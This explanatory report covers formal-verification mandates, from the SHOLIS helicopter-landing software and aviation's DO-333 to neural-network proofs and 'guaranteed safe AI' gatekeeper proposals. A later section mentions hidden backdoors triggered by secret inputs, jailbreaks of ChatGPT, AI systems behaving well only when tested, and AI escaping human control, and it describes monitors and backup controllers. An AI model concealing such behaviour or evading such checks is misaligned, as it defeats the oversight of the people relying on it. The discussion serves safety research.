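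Some requirements could not be expressed in Z. Amey gives the example that SHOLIS had to keep working while someone removed and replaced its circuit boards. He reports that problems with such requirements appeared only in the acceptance tests, and that sea trials and early use revealed no errors.

Proof did not crowd out testing on SHOLIS, although opponents of a mandate fear that proof takes money from testing. Testing took 37 per cent of the effort and proof 6.5 per cent, or a little over one person-year. However, the standard required both. Amey afterwards described the project as good evidence for abandoning comprehensive unit testing wherever engineers use languages like SPARK. His case was reasonable, because unit testing had been slow, and King and colleagues checked a sample of the faults it found outside the two calculations and confirmed that code proof would have caught them. But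 a team that followed his advice would need another way to find faults like those in the two calculations.

The figure of 6.5 per cent covers the cost of writing the proof annotations but not the Z specification, which Praxis would have written anyway. A company new to Z would have to count the specification and the training too.

### How far one project can support a general claim

SHOLIS disproved the claim that nobody could meet the standard, since one example is enough to do that. It is much weaker evidence that proof generally finds faults more cheaply than testing does, as King and colleagues acknowledge. They had a single commercial project with no comparison group, and they had not analysed how serious the faults were.

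The order of the work also affected the figures. Z proof was the first activity whose main purpose was to find faults, so the easiest ones were still there to find. Most code proof came after a good deal of unit testing, which biased its figures the other way. Some of the numbers are also too small to rank the methods. Another table of the project's results, *Fault Breakdown*, differs by fractions of a per cent and puts integration testing slightly ahead of code proof.

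Littlewood (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, raises a more basic problem with counting faults. He cites research at IBM, where 30 per cent of the faults that appeared in use would each occur at most once in 5,000 years of operation across all the sites. Removing ten of these prevents about one failure in 500 years, whereas removing a single fault that occurs once a year prevents 500. The code proofs on SHOLIS mostly found unlikely errors, while unit testing found several that could have appeared in realistic use, so code proof's lead over unit testing may be weak evidence about reliability.

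The team was unusual too. All the provers had worked with formal methods for several years, and three of the study's four authors worked for the company that sold SPARK. The program ran as a single process on one processor, and King and colleagues doubt they could have achieved as much on a system spread over many computers.

### From prescribed methods to goals

The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997) replaced the interim standard. Jones and Thomas say that it added examples from SHOLIS and kept the requirement for formal methods, so experience with the requirement did not initially lead the Ministry to drop it.

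| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 1991 | Interim 00-55 requires formal methods |
| August 1997 | Issue 2 of 00-55 keeps the requirement |
| December 2004 | A new interim version of 00-56 appears |
| April 2005 | The Ministry declares 00-55 obsolete |
| June 2007 | Issue 4 of 00-56 replaces the interim version |
| December 2014 | 00-55 returns as an interim standard with a different approach |
| July 2021 | The Ministry publishes the current version of 00-55 |

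00-55 was prescriptive, meaning that it told developers which methods to use. Issue 4 of 00-56 was goal-based, so it let developers choose their methods but required them to show with evidence that the result was safe. According to *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a paper on how to assess such evidence, one of the subtlest questions is whether there is enough of it. Under 00-55, an assessor could at least check whether the required proofs existed.

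Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, says the Ministry had expected 00-56 to explain how to develop and buy safety-related software, but that this guidance "proved elusive despite a number of attempts". The obsolete 00-55 remained among the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The Ministry decided to reissue it because it needed clarity and consistency when buying software.

The new version did not bring back the mandate. DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the Ministry's procurement organisation, lists five objectives. Contractors must define safety requirements for the software and programmable electronics, preserve them as the design becomes more detailed, show that the product meets them, and deal with failures caused by unintended behaviour. The fifth is that confidence in the other four should match the product's contribution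 to the risk. For methods, the standard relies on open civil standards, including IEC 61508, and a contractor who chose IEC 61508 would face only a graded recommendation to use formal methods.

### Cost, skills and doubts about benefit

The minister's answers in 1989 suggest that the Ministry made the change partly because it preferred to use international standards, and civil ones for critical software had become available. This reason has nothing to do with whether proof worked. It is unclear how much it mattered compared with the usual objections to formal methods, which are cost, a shortage of skilled people and doubts about the benefit.

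The evidence on cost is mixed. Kuhn, Chandramouli and Butler (2002) write that formal methods are widely recognised as expensive and that their use has been largely limited to high-risk areas. SHOLIS suggests that proofs need not be expensive, at least for a company that already writes formal specifications. Jones and Thomas describe a case in which proof came late. The British nuclear regulator decided that the protection software for the Sizewell B reactor needed formal verification, but an American company had developed its 100,000 lines of code without a formal specification, so engineers had to translate the existing documents into mathematics by hand. The work ran from 1989 to 1993 and cost £7 million, and the team grew to more than 80 people.

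Chapman describes a similar failure on a smaller scale. The developers of a control system planned to write and test it as usual, then convert it to SPARK to satisfy the regulatory requirements. The conversion forced late changes to the code, progress slowed, and the finished system did not meet its requirements. A mandate is therefore likely to cost manufacturers far more if they leave it until the end than if they plan for it. This matters for neural networks because developers often train them first and try to verify them later.

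Companies also worry about setting a precedent. Thomas attended a meeting at NATS, the British air traffic control company, about using SPARK for a new system. Someone objected that if NATS gave its regulator formal proofs once, the regulator might always ask for them. Jones and Thomas add that major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory at the highest level of IEC 61508.

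A lack of skills was an obstacle in the 1980s and 1990s. Jones and Thomas say the most important single difficulty was probably the small number of people with the right background. But training could reduce the skills gap. Praxis found that computer science graduates could begin to read a formal specification after a five-day course, though learning to write a good one took longer. Only one of the four people who worked on the SHOLIS proofs had used the SPARK proof tools before.

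The best argument against prescribing methods is the doubt about their benefit. Ladkin (2017), in *The Use of Formal Methods*, points out that nobody has reliably shown that particular ways of developing software cause it to be good. He imagines a company that has a summer intern do its formal proofs. Even if she does them well, it is doubtful whether the company has "used formal methods" in the sense of IEC 61508, because she may have misunderstood the requirements, or the engineers may have changed the design after she checked it.

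Ladkin doesn't conclude that standards should leave the method open. He wants them to require specific results about the product:

1. The functional requirements are rigorous, and someone has checked that they are consistent and, as far as their language allows, complete.
2. The design meets the requirements.
3. The source code meets the design.
4. The program on the processor does what the source code states.
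5. Run-time errors cannot cause or contribute to dangerous failures.

The manufacturer would have to demonstrate each of these rigorously and put the results in the safety case. SHOLIS came close on several points. On the fourth, the team relied on a commercial compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor. They found a bug in the part of the compiler that speeds up programs and switched that part off.

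The interim 00-55 specified proofs at two levels, so it was closer to Ladkin's list than to the vague wording he criticises. His criticism therefore applies less to 00-55 than to standards that just name "formal methods", and it is a reason to write mandates in terms of results.

### What the standard did for SPARK

The history of SPARK is a direct test of the claim that a mandate brings in money for better tools. The standard didn't create SPARK, which Jones and Thomas trace to RSRE research that the government declassified in the 1970s and to a team at Southampton University that built the first tools for a version of Pascal. Two members of that team defined the Ada version in 1987, two years before the draft standard. The state had therefore helped pay for the tool by funding research before it required anyone to use it.

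But the standard did give the SPARK tools a demanding user. Chapman says that SHOLIS revealed many ways to improve the main SPARK tool and that Praxis put many of them into later releases. For example, the tools could not summarise a group of variables in a proof, which is one reason the annotations at the top of the program became so long. In the 1999 version of their SHOLIS study, King and colleagues expected the next release to help with this, as a result of SHOLIS and other projects. In the 2000 version, they reported that the latest release included some support for such summaries.

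Other customers mostly wanted something other than proof from SPARK. Lockheed used it to write about 80 per cent of the main software for the mission computer on its C130J transport aircraft, and reported saving 80 per cent of its expected budget for one expensive kind of test that civil aircraft rules require. Before those tests it used only SPARK's most basic analysis, which finds mistakes such as reading a variable before it has a value. The proofs were done later in Britain, where the Royal Air Force had asked for additional verification. A smart-card company used SPARK for the core of a security system because it had to meet a strict security standard, and Chapman singles out the analysis of how information flows through the program as useful there.

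Some buyers chose proof without a mandate. NATS went ahead with SPARK for its new system, despite the objection about precedent. The US National Security Agency paid Praxis for a trial project, found no faults in the software and called the team's productivity the highest it had ever seen. According to Jones and Thomas, the trial led to no sales of the tools and no further projects for the agency. The strongest point in this history for supporters of a mandate is probably that even an excellent result did not create demand.

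The standard seems to have sped up the development of SPARK's proof features, while other income funded the rest of the tool. The effect also depended on the Ministry being the customer, because it could write 00-55 into the contract for SHOLIS and pay for the extra work. A committee that writes standards for the open market can impose the cost but has no budget to cover it, so small manufacturers might leave the market before the tools improved.

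### A specification to prove against

SHOLIS began with over 4,000 written requirements, and the engineers could express most of the important ones mathematically. The limits for each helicopter were already tables of numbers. For any set of sensor readings, the specification determined whether the alarm should sound, so a proof could cover both missed warnings and false ones.

If a navy now wanted a neural network to decide from camera images of the deck whether a helicopter can land, the project would fail at the first step on Ladkin's list, because nobody can write down which images show a safe deck. The manufacturer could prove local robustness, but this corresponds to neither half of the SHOLIS property.

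The Z proofs, the most productive activity on SHOLIS, would be lost as well. They were mostly about the specification itself, and they found contradictions and missing cases before the code existed. Without a full specification, there is little to check this way. Networks with a few physical inputs are an intermediate case. The fault in property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks came to light much as the Z proofs exposed invariants that were too strong.

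Repairing faults is also different for neural networks. When a proof about SHOLIS failed, an engineer could read the specification or the code to find and correct the mistake, and the structure of the program limited how much had to be proved again. A network has no line of code that corresponds to a wrong answer, so its developers usually retrain it and then have to repeat all the proofs. Rounding was a problem in only two small calculations on SHOLIS, while a neural network consists almost entirely of calculations of that kind.

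The experience with 00-55 applies most directly to the ordinary software around a network. In the landing system, this would include the code that rejects a faulty camera image, compares the wind with the helicopter's limits and overrides the network when the wind exceeds them. Engineers can specify this code fully, and SHOLIS shows that a capable team could prove much about it at a modest cost.

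## Aviation software: proof accepted in place of some tests

Unlike the British military, which mandated formal verification, civil aviation left it optional and set rules for developers who choose it. DO-178C, issued in late 2011, is the standard by which aviation authorities judge the software in commercial aircraft. *DO-333 Certification Case Studies* (Cofer and Miller, 2014) describes the standard's supplement, DO-333, as guidance for developers "wishing to use" formal methods. Other developers can meet DO-178C with tests and reviews. Developers have an incentive to use formal methods because a proof can replace tests that would otherwise be compulsory.

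Replacing tests with proof can bring large savings. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that some projects spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. It also reports that nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements since DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, appeared in 1992. With a record that good, accident statistics could hardly show whether proof made aircraft safer, so the case for proof was mainly about cost. Engineers from Airbus, Dassault and AdaCore, a company that develops SPARK tools, helped write the article, and all three companies had an interest in a favourable account.

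### What the developer has to justify

Suppose a function receives a rudder command between −30 and 30 degrees and has to limit it to 20 degrees either way. A tester might try −30, −20, 0, 20 and 30. To prove the function correct, an engineer writes a contract stating that commands from −20 to 20 pass through unchanged, higher ones become 20 and lower ones become −20. A tool then proves that the code meets the contract for every command from −30 to 30.

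Before this proof can replace the tests, the developer has to justify three things:

- **The method is sound.** DO-178C doesn't allow unsound tools. Developers generally also have to qualify a proof tool, which means showing that it is dependable. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that such tools had rarely gone through this process, which is why NASA paid for a study of its feasibility from 2014 to 2016.
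- **The model represents the software.** The tool reads source code, but the aircraft runs the compiled version. The developer has to show that the proven properties survive compilation.
- **The assumptions hold.** If a faulty sensor can produce a command of 45 degrees, the proof doesn't cover it.

DO-178C also makes testers measure which parts of the code their tests have run. Code that no test reaches may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or something that shouldn't be in the program. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four activities:

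1. Check that there is a proof for every requirement, and that every assumption is justified.
2. Check that the requirements specify an output for all input conditions, and the input conditions for all outputs.
3. Show that no output depends on an input that it shouldn't depend on.
4. Look for code that no requirement calls for, by review or another method that isn't formal.

The check on the requirements catches errors that no proof tool can report. If the contract said only that the output lies between −20 and 20, a function that always returned 0 would satisfy it, but the pilot would be unable to control the rudder. A reviewer who asked what the output should be for a command of 10 degrees would notice the gap. Even so, Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement.

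The search for unnecessary code is needed because a proof can succeed no matter what the program's unreachable parts contain. Testing is better at finding such code because it shows which lines never ran.

### Experience at Airbus and Dassault

Airbus began moving formal tools from research projects to its avionics teams in 2001. It used "unit proof", which works much like the rudder example, for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M. DO-178B did not provide for this, so Airbus had to persuade the certification authorities to accept proof as an alternative.

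| What Airbus has to check | How it checks it |
|---|---|
| Each function meets its detailed requirements, for normal and abnormal inputs | Proof, in place of unit tests |
| The compiler preserves the proven properties | Analysis of the compiled code |
| The functions work together | Tests |
| The timing is right and the software works with the hardware | Tests |
| The program has no unreachable code | Manual review |

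DO-178C still requires tests of the software on its target computer, however much the developer has proved. A proof about source code can't reveal a processor that behaves differently from its manual or a faulty connection to a sensor. Airbus also uses formal tools to calculate running times and memory use, and to look for run-time errors, but doesn't treat these analyses as substitutes for tests.

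Moy and Ledinot say that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra analysis of the compiled code, mainly because it made maintenance easier. They give no figure for the saving.

Dassault began experimenting in 2004 with proofs about the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. The engineers wanted to show that abnormal inputs could never break a few hundred assertions, most of which were limits on a value. They analysed units of about 50,000 lines of code. They proved about 85 per cent of the assertions with a tool based on abstract interpretation and used theorem provers for the rest.

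Setting up the analysis took an expert about one person-month. Checking the assertions by hand took about as long, but the engineers had to repeat it for every release, while the tools could rerun their analysis automatically. Proof therefore saved no labor on the first release and about one person-month on each later one. It would save about nine person-months over ten releases, unless a major change to the program forced the expert to start again.

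However, Dassault had never tested these assertions, because its engineers expected such tests to be costly and inconclusive. Proof replaced manual analysis there. Moy and Ledinot write in their introduction that both companies used proof for work they had previously done by testing, but their own account supports this only for Airbus.

NASA published three worked examples of DO-333, all on a flight guidance system with two channels. They use theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, the three classes of method that DO-333 recognises. Cofer and Miller explain that the examples show what evidence a developer could submit, not a complete certification effort. The examples are useful to an engineer preparing an application, but they can't show whether proof costs less than testing or finds more faults.

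Airbus was using proof a decade before DO-178C allowed it to replace tests, which matters for the argument that a mandate would pay for better tools. HCSS's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of conference slides, lists investment by software suppliers and tool vendors as part of the background to the supplement. Some of those vendors had employees in the drafting group, including Amey of Praxis. In this industry the investment came before the supplement, probably in large part because companies expected to save on tests.

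### Does proof crowd out testing?

Airbus replaced some tests with proof, but DO-333 lets a developer drop the unit tests for a requirement only if a proof covers the same requirement and the four activities are complete. If the tool can't analyse a function, as happened with two calculations on SHOLIS, the function still needs its tests. Developers must also still test the whole program on its hardware.

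Opponents of a mandate are more worried that proofs would take money and attention from other safety work. A company might pay for its proofs by cutting back on simulator trials, or assign its best engineers to the proofs and leave the hazard analysis to someone less experienced. DO-178C sets objectives for verifying software but doesn't set budgets for the rest of the aircraft, so a company could do either and still comply.

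There is very little evidence on whether companies spend the time they save through proof on other safety work. Airbus and Dassault reported that proof saved effort, but Moy and Ledinot don't say what the companies did with any time this freed up. They may have spent it on better integration tests or finished sooner. The SHOLIS figures don't settle the question either, because that contract required both proof and testing.

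The aviation experience also comes from companies that chose to use proof. A company with that choice will use proof where it expects to save money, so its proofs are unlikely to strain its budget. Under a mandate, it would also have to prove properties of software for which proof costs more than testing. If the mandate gave no credit for those proofs and kept all the old tests, the company would have to fund the proofs on top of its existing testing. The success of DO-333 is therefore some evidence that proof and testing can coexist, but it doesn't show that they would under a mandate.

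It should be possible to collect better evidence. A manufacturer that switched from unit tests to unit proof between two similar aircraft could compare how many hours its engineers worked on integration testing, hazard analysis and simulator trials for each, and how many faults they found late. If the hours fell and late faults increased after the switch, the opponents would have a strong case.

### Why test coverage fails for neural networks

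Cofer (2023) argues in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the usual measure of test coverage doesn't work for neural networks, because 100 per cent is too easy to reach. A network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can run nearly all of its code.

Measuring test coverage by neurons instead of lines of code hardly helps. For example, the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1) + ReLU(x−2) might be required to keep y at or below 1.5 for every x from 0 to 3. At x = 0 all three neurons are off and y is 0. At x = 2.4 all three are on and y is 1.4. Both tests pass, and together they put every neuron in both states, but the network still breaks the requirement for every x above 2.5.

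Cofer also considers DO-178C's rules on traceability irrelevant to networks. In ordinary avionics software, an engineer can trace each piece of code to the requirement it implements. In a network, nobody chose an individual weight to meet a particular requirement, so a reviewer can't look for weights that shouldn't be there.

This is a good argument for using proof. If developers can't rely on coverage to reveal unintended behaviour, they need another method, and a proof covers the inputs between the tests. But Cofer, who works on formal verification himself, lists it as one of three ways to justify the absence of unintended behaviour in a simple network. The others are traditional mathematical reasoning and extremely dense sets of training and test data.

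### ForMuLA: estimating the life of a bearing

In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published the results of a joint trial called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance). The trial, described in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, used a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. An estimate that is too high could leave a worn bearing in service, and one too low would waste a good one.

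This application is also the source of VNN-COMP's benchmark on aircraft parts. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes three convolutional networks, which differ in their number of filters and the size of their input, and three types of property:

| Property | Condition on inputs | What the output should do |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Between 2 and 16 inputs change by up to a set amount, from 5 to 40 per cent | Stay close to the original estimate |
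| Monotonicity | Inputs shift steadily in one direction, by 5 to 20 per cent | Move in the expected direction |
| If-then | Inputs lie in given ranges | Lie in a given range |

The robustness and monotonicity properties are local, meaning that each covers inputs near one recorded case. The if-then properties are more like those of the ACAS Xu networks, because an engineer can state them without a recorded case.

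EASA's summary of the trial omits the number of properties proved or refuted, but the winner of VNN-COMP 2026 settled all 62 questions in the benchmark, 17 of them with counterexamples. The rules that Ladner and colleagues describe cap the total time per benchmark at six hours, so the average question took less than six minutes.

Some of the 17 counterexamples may not be faults. If the measurements of wear rise by 40 per cent, the estimated life of the bearing probably should change. An engineer has to decide which changes in the measurements are noise and which are real wear before anyone can tell whether a failed robustness property indicates a fault. That decision requires knowledge of bearings, which a verifier can't supply.

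In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) made the proofs manageable in two steps. They first replaced each global property, which should hold everywhere, with a set of local properties around the test data points. They then combined abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for counterexamples.

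The replacement requires much less computation, but it leaves gaps between the test points. For a network with 16 inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a proof that lets every input move by 0.05 either way covers a tenth of each input's range. It therefore covers 0.1¹⁶ of the whole domain, and a million such proofs would cover at most one part in ten billion. If the network had only two inputs, 100 such proofs could cover the whole domain.

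This calculation overstates the gaps, because real bearings produce only a small part of the possible combinations of measurements, and the test points lie in that part. But someone has to show how much of that part the proofs cover. Kirov and colleagues leave mathematical bounds on this approximation to future work, so their proofs are evidence for the global properties but don't establish them.

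EASA concludes that formal methods, together with statistical techniques, can provide concrete evidence about a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It presents them as part of verification and doesn't claim that they made testing unnecessary. It also says the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks.

Collins had an interest in this conclusion. Cofer's slides list "positioning Collins as a tech leader" among the project's goals, and he is one of Kirov's co-authors on the bearing study. He also helped draft DO-333 and wrote the NASA case studies with Miller. His experience makes him a good guide to what the methods can do, but the case for using them in aviation would be stronger if more of the evidence came from people who had not helped develop them.

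EASA planned a follow-up in MLEAP, a research project with Airbus Protect and two other partners. EASA lists the project's three applications as speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, and visual inspection for maintenance. Speech and images should be a harder test than bearings.

### Requirements that cover only part of the behaviour

The three things a developer has to justify under DO-333 make sense for neural networks too. The tool still has to be sound. Rounding makes it harder to show that the model represents the software, but the process Cofer outlines for machine learning has a separate step to show that the program on the aircraft preserves the trained network's properties. The product can check an assumption about an input's range every time it runs.

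The completeness check is much harder to meet. The rudder function's contract fixes the output for every command, but stability and monotonicity don't fix the estimate for a bearing. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) calls them non-functional requirements, meaning that they describe how the estimate should behave without specifying its value. A network that outputs "1,000 hours" for every bearing is perfectly stable and never raises its estimate as wear increases. It has the same fault as the rudder function that always returns 0.

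If-then properties can exclude this network by requiring a short remaining life whenever the wear is severe. Engineers could add more properties with narrower ranges until every possible input had an acceptable range of answers. But for the cases in between, they would need to know how long each bearing will last, which is what the network is meant to predict. ACAS Xu is an exception because its networks copy an existing table.

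This limits which tests a proof can replace. A proof of stability could replace tests in which engineers alter the measurements slightly and look for sudden jumps in the estimate, but not tests that compare the network's estimates with how long real bearings ran before they failed. DO-333's rule that each requirement needs its own evidence handles this well, as long as accuracy is one of the requirements. If a manufacturer listed only the properties it could prove, it could have a proof for every requirement without anyone having checked whether the estimates were right.

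Checking only some properties can still reveal faults. Cofer reports a study of a Boeing collision-avoidance network in which a verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. The study also found that the aircraft didn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which the engineers could see was wrong without a complete specification.

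Cofer also describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a monitor predicts where the network's plan and a conventional backup plan would take the aircraft, and can switch to the backup. The engineers tested it with an intentionally defective network. A fallback like this protects against errors that the specified properties don't cover.

The industry's standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, was still in development when Kirov (2026) discussed it in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*. Cofer proposed starting with two groups of networks. For software whose failure would have only minor effects, he would treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. For more critical uses, he would accept only simple networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs, and require a justification that they have no unintended behaviour.

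By his account, those simple networks mostly save memory or computing time on tasks that engineers can already do in other ways. Networks are most useful for vision, where they are also hardest to verify.

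## Proposals to require safety proofs for advanced AI

Some researchers want a far broader mandate than Defence Standard 00-55, one that would forbid anyone to deploy a powerful AI system without a proof that it is safe. Their main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. They fear that it could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

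### Why testing may not be enough

The case for requiring proof is strongest where tests can mislead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. It adds that someone could hide a backdoor in a model, a harmful behaviour triggered only by a secret input, so well that testers would have practically no chance of finding it.

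A capable system might also recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then. If so, its failure rate on random tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use, however many tests it passed.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that even the most intelligent machine cannot prove a false theorem, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check a proof regardless of its source. A regulator could therefore accept a proof from an AI system that it doesn't trust.

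Tegmark and Omohundro also compare their proposal to drug approval, where a company has to satisfy government experts before it can sell a new drug. This is a good argument for making AI developers show that their systems are safe. But drug companies do this with clinical trials, which are tests, so the comparison doesn't show that the evidence has to be a proof.

### Proof-carrying code and guaranteed safe AI

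Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful software to be proof-carrying code, meaning that it comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Hardware would check the proof and would not run software without a valid one. A global standard would require all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in this check. Other machines would have similar checks. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, the design program, the chips running it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones meant to spread the virus would each require a proof of safety.

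The proposal would also change what kind of AI people use. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover algorithms, which AI tools would then turn into ordinary code with proofs. Nobody knows whether this is possible for everything a large language model can do. If it isn't, the mandate would amount to a ban on the most capable systems. Some supporters might welcome that, but they should then argue openly for a ban.

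Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, allow more options. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

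| Part | Scale | Weak option | Stronger option | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0–7 | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks define some of the terms | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
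| Verifier | 0–10 | 1: improvised tests | 8: a search that shows how much it has not yet covered | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only verifiers at level 8 or above as strong. But a high level for one component can't make up for a low level in another. A level 10 proof that relies on a level 1 world model would be flawless, but it would apply only to a simulator that nobody understands. A standard based on this scheme would therefore need separate minimum levels for the world model, the safety specification and the verifier.

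A standard would also need a narrower definition of a guarantee than the one Dalrymple and colleagues use. They accept some guarantees that hold only asymptotically, meaning the risk estimate becomes reliable as computing time grows without limit. A buyer who reads "guaranteed safe" is unlikely to expect that.

### Checking plans instead of weights

In this design, the verifier can approve each output before it takes effect, without proving anything about the network that produced it. Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, which now holds 50 units.

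- **World model:** each hour, the level rises by the amount pumped and falls by the amount the town uses, which is between 5 and 10 units.
- **Specification:** the level stays between 20 and 90 units for the next six hours.
- **Plan:** the AI proposes to pump 8 units an hour.

After six hours the level is at least 50 + 6 × (8 − 10) = 38 and at most 50 + 6 × (8 − 5) = 68. The level stays within this range throughout the six hours, so the verifier accepts the plan. If the AI proposed 15 units an hour, the level could reach 50 + 6 × (15 − 5) = 110. The verifier would reject that plan and leave the pump to a simple backup controller.

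The arithmetic is the same whether the AI has three neurons or a trillion parameters, so current verifiers' limits on network size don't matter here. The approval is temporary because at 8 units an hour the level could pass 90 after a little over 13 hours, so the AI has to submit a new plan before then. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest short time horizons partly to make verification easier.

If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 25 units an hour, it will be empty in about three hours despite the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system that takes over when the monitor finds them.

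The verifier must also cover every way the system can affect the world. The pump controller has only one, but a chatbot affects the world through whatever people do after reading its answers. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a robust definition of harmful advice would require a very detailed world model.

### Missing models, missing data and few examples

Critics reply that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has an adequate formal model of the physical or social world. Advocates describe, for example, a system that verifies that the risk of harm from any given DNA sequence is below a set limit. Critics argue that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, especially simple cell.

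Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most 0.1 per cent at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90 per cent, over 100 steps, but the guarantee falls to 37 per cent over 1,000. The 0.1 per cent bound also has to be justified, and a system that searches through many plans may find the ones for which the model is wrong.

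They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This is one of their weaker replies, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can sometimes find it by trial and error, while a verifier needs a model that is good enough for every plan it might approve.

Proponents' best reply is to propose a narrower guarantee, that DNA synthesisers provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires a list of forbidden sequences and a rule for recognising close variants, but not a simulation of the body. The synthesiser could still make a dangerous virus that nobody had listed. The critics are therefore right about the general guarantee, but their objection doesn't rule out the narrower one.

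*On Controllability of AI* (2020), by contrast, raises doubts even about a perfect model of today's physics. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are reliable within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those limits. That answer seems sufficient, since errors in models of people and cells are a much more pressing problem.

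Even a perfect model would need data about the present state of the world. Critics point to a map of a human brain fragment, completed by Google researchers in 2024, that covered about a millionth of the brain and took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept in a footnote that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They would infer the missing facts from observations and allow generously for uncertainty.

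This works if the uncertainty is small. If the gauge on the water tank may be wrong by 5 units, the verifier can start from a range of 45 to 55. The plan to pump 8 units an hour still passes, with a final level between 33 and 73. But if the operators know only that the level is between 20 and 90, no plan passes even for the first hour, because the pump would have to supply at least 10 units to protect against the lowest level and at most 5 to protect against the highest. With too little data, a sound verifier would thus reject every plan rather than approve an unsafe one, and it would often be useless for systems that deal with human bodies or societies.

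The critics' third objection is that hardly any working examples of such proofs exist. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they didn't prove that the lander would land safely. Self-driving cars have no proof that they will never crash. Critics say that if such guarantees were practical, someone would already have produced some for their commercial value.

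The advocates' best example comes from HACMS, a cybersecurity programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Attackers spent a long time trying to break into systems, including a manned helicopter, that had formally verified components. Those components, which included the operating-system core seL4, withstood the attacks. This shows that proof can stop capable attackers when engineers can specify what "secure" means. It doesn't show that anyone can prove a helicopter will fly safely, still less that a general-purpose AI will behave well. Such proofs may be possible, but a committee that required them now would be asking manufacturers to do something nobody has demonstrated.

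### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, set out to produce better examples. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with a plan by Dalrymple (*Safeguarded AI*, 2024) and has a budget of £59 million. According to the revised plan (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026), the original aim was to use frontier AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier like the one for the water tank.

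Since then the programme has changed in three ways:

- It cancelled the development of specialised AI for this work and moved the £18 million to general tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview, Dalrymple explains that he now expects ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.
- It dropped a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, gives the reason that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.
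- It gave up on the gatekeeper as a near-term policy. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that a timely international consensus has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

Failed proofs are not among these reasons. ARIA still funds formal verification and expects the programme to run until the end of 2027. But the cancelled call might have produced the kind of physical example critics ask for. The best-funded attempt to build support for a gatekeeper has therefore not shown that the idea works or fully tested it, and the person now in charge thinks agreement on it is unlikely to come in time.

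### Language models and NIST's theorem

Direct proofs about neural networks have only covered networks far smaller than today's leading language models. Even the transformers in the 2026 verification competition were tiny by comparison. No public proof appears to establish any broad safety property of a leading language model's weights.

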